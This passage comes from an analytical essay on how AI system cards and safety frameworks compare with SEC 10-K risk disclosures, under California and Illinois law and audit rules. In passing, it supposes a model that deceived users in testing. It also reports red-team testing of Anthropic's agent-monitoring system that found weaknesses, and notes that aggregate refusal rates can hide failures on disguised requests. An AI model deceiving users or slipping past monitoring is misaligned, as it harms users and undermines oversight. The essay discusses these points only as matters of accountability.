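Pao and colleagues advise companies to use plain, nontechnical language in public statements, because a court is less likely to measure it against a statutory or industry definition. Plain statements can be specific enough for investigators to check, such as "The car dragged her about 20 feet," or too vague for anyone to prove false, such as "We put safety first."

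However, the reason they give favours vagueness. They note that courts often treat general statements about safety as puffery, meaning promotional talk that a reasonable person wouldn't rely on. A company that chooses plain words to avoid being tested will therefore prefer "we put safety first". But they also discourage vagueness by telling companies to document the factual basis for every claim about AI before making it, and to give each term the same meaning in every document.

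A system card is a public statement and, in California, also a way to meet a legal requirement, so a developer can follow the advice only up to a point. The developer has to summarise its test results, but the law doesn't say how exact the summary must be. For example, the same hypothetical test could be summarised as "the model broke into 3 of 20 practice networks without help" or as "the model showed limited hacking ability".

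AI safety also has few agreed definitions like the one for Level 4, so claims that use technical terms are harder to test. A developer's own framework can supply definitions. If it defines "high risk" by a score, readers can check a claim that a model falls below that level. xAI removed its numerical limit for dishonest answers, which a court could have used as a standard.

### Test results, judgments, warnings and promises

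System cards contain several kinds of statement that rarely appear in risk-factor sections, and different evidence would disprove each kind.

| Kind of statement | Invented example | What would show it to be wrong | Closest match in company disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | "The model refused 97% of harmful requests" | Repeating the test | A figure in the accounts |
| Judgment | "We rate this risk as low" | Evidence that the company didn't believe it or had no basis for it | An opinion |
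| Warning | "The model may help attackers find flaws" | Very little, unless it has already happened | A risk factor |
| Promise | "We will test every model before release" | The release of an untested model | A stated plan |

Test results are statements of present fact, so even a developer with listed shares couldn't use the 1995 safe harbor to defend a false one. Warnings can also conflict with test results. If a model has already deceived its users in a developer's tests, saying that it "may" deceive them presents a known problem as hypothetical, as Facebook's warning about the misuse of data did.

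A precise and accurate result can still mislead readers. Suppose a developer tests its model on 900 crude harmful requests and 100 disguised ones, and the model refuses all of the crude requests but only 70 of the disguised ones. If the developer reports only the overall refusal rate of 97%, readers can't tell that the model failed to refuse 30% of the disguised requests.

Overall refusal rate = (900 + 70) ÷ 1,000 = 97%

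Refusal rate for disguised requests = 70 ÷ 100 = 70%

The developer can truthfully publish the 97%, but a reader worried about skilled attackers needs the 70%. The usual complaint about risk-factor sections is that they contain too few facts. A system card can contain many facts and still mislead readers if the company chooses which tests to run and which results to report.

### Readers who cannot sell their exposure

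Researchers could study risk factors because trading gives shares a market price. That price also helps investors who never open the 10-K, because if informed traders read a warning and sell, others can buy at a price that already reflects it. A patient whose hospital uses a flawed model benefits from experts reading the system card only if those experts persuade the hospital or a regulator to act.

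Share prices would be a poor substitute even for listed developers. A system card usually comes out on the same day as the model, so investors react to the model's abilities and price as well as its risks. The share price also reflects only the harm that shareholders expect to pay for. If a model does $10 billion of damage and the developer pays $500 million in compensation, its market value should fall by roughly $500 million plus the value of any lost business, while other people bear the remaining $9.5 billion of damage.

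Customers can respond to a system card by choosing another model, but the sales data that would show this are mostly private. In March 2026, a federal judge in California refused xAI's request to block a state law on disclosing training data while the case continues, reasoning that the disclosures could help consumers judge a model's quality and reliability. xAI is appealing. The ruling doesn't show that many consumers read such disclosures.

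Members of the public may face a risk from a model they have never used. A shareholder worried by a 10-K can sell the shares, and one who keeps them can lose no more than they invested. Someone who lives near the target of an AI-assisted attack has no similar way to escape or limit the harm. A warning helps the public mainly if it leads a government or the developer to reduce the danger.

Regulators can act, and they receive information that the public doesn't. Large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Charnock and colleagues favour this split, with general summaries for the public and sensitive details for regulators and trusted outsiders. It protects trade secrets and security, but readers can't tell from a vague system card whether the regulator received a precise account.

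Other developers can't read the confidential reports, so they can't learn good practice from them as companies did from the SEC's public comment letters. The states will publish annual summaries of critical safety incidents, starting in 2027 in California, but the summaries won't name the developers. Because there are so few developers, officials may have to remove a lot of detail to keep them anonymous.

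### Who checks the documents?

The state AI laws require officials to review reports of critical safety incidents, but they don't set up regular reviews of system cards and frameworks like the SEC's reviews of 10-Ks. An attorney general can sue over a misleading statement, but a lawsuit is an expensive way to get a phrase clarified. The laws also let developers publish on their own websites and remove superseded versions, whereas companies' old filings stay on EDGAR.

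AI documents are also harder to compare with their peers. Thousands of companies file 10-Ks, but only twelve developers had published safety frameworks in Zhu's study. With twelve documents, any phrase that two developers shared would count as common under the measure of standardization described earlier. Twelve developers are also too few to split into groups as large as those Nelson and Pritchard compared.

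Outside testers partly make up for this, because they can examine the model itself. A tester can give a model thousands of dangerous requests and count how many it answers, whereas an investor can't test in advance whether a company's largest customer will leave. Charnock and colleagues report that a staff member at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. They also report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to unreleased versions of their safeguards, and used the weaknesses the testers found to strengthen those safeguards.

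These tests depend on the developer's cooperation when they involve unreleased models or internal systems. The state laws require a large developer to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but they don't set a minimum, so a developer could comply by saying that none did.

An audit requirement would make some outside checking compulsory. An August 2025 version of California's bill included a section on audits (Stanford Law School, 2025), but the enacted law doesn't. Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins (2026) call the requirement a significant new obligation with no equivalent in California or New York.

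From January 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to the unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated and why, and how well its internal controls work. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

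The Illinois audit goes further in one respect than the audit of a 10-K, which doesn't cover the risk factors. It covers all the duties in the same section of the act, including the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor may therefore have to compare what a developer published with its internal test results.

The audit has limits, partly because the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again the following year. The act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", which accountants have for financial statements, but AI safety has no standards as well established. The auditor also checks whether the developer followed its framework, not whether the framework is strict enough, so a developer that promises to test for a danger "where appropriate" could pass after very little testing.
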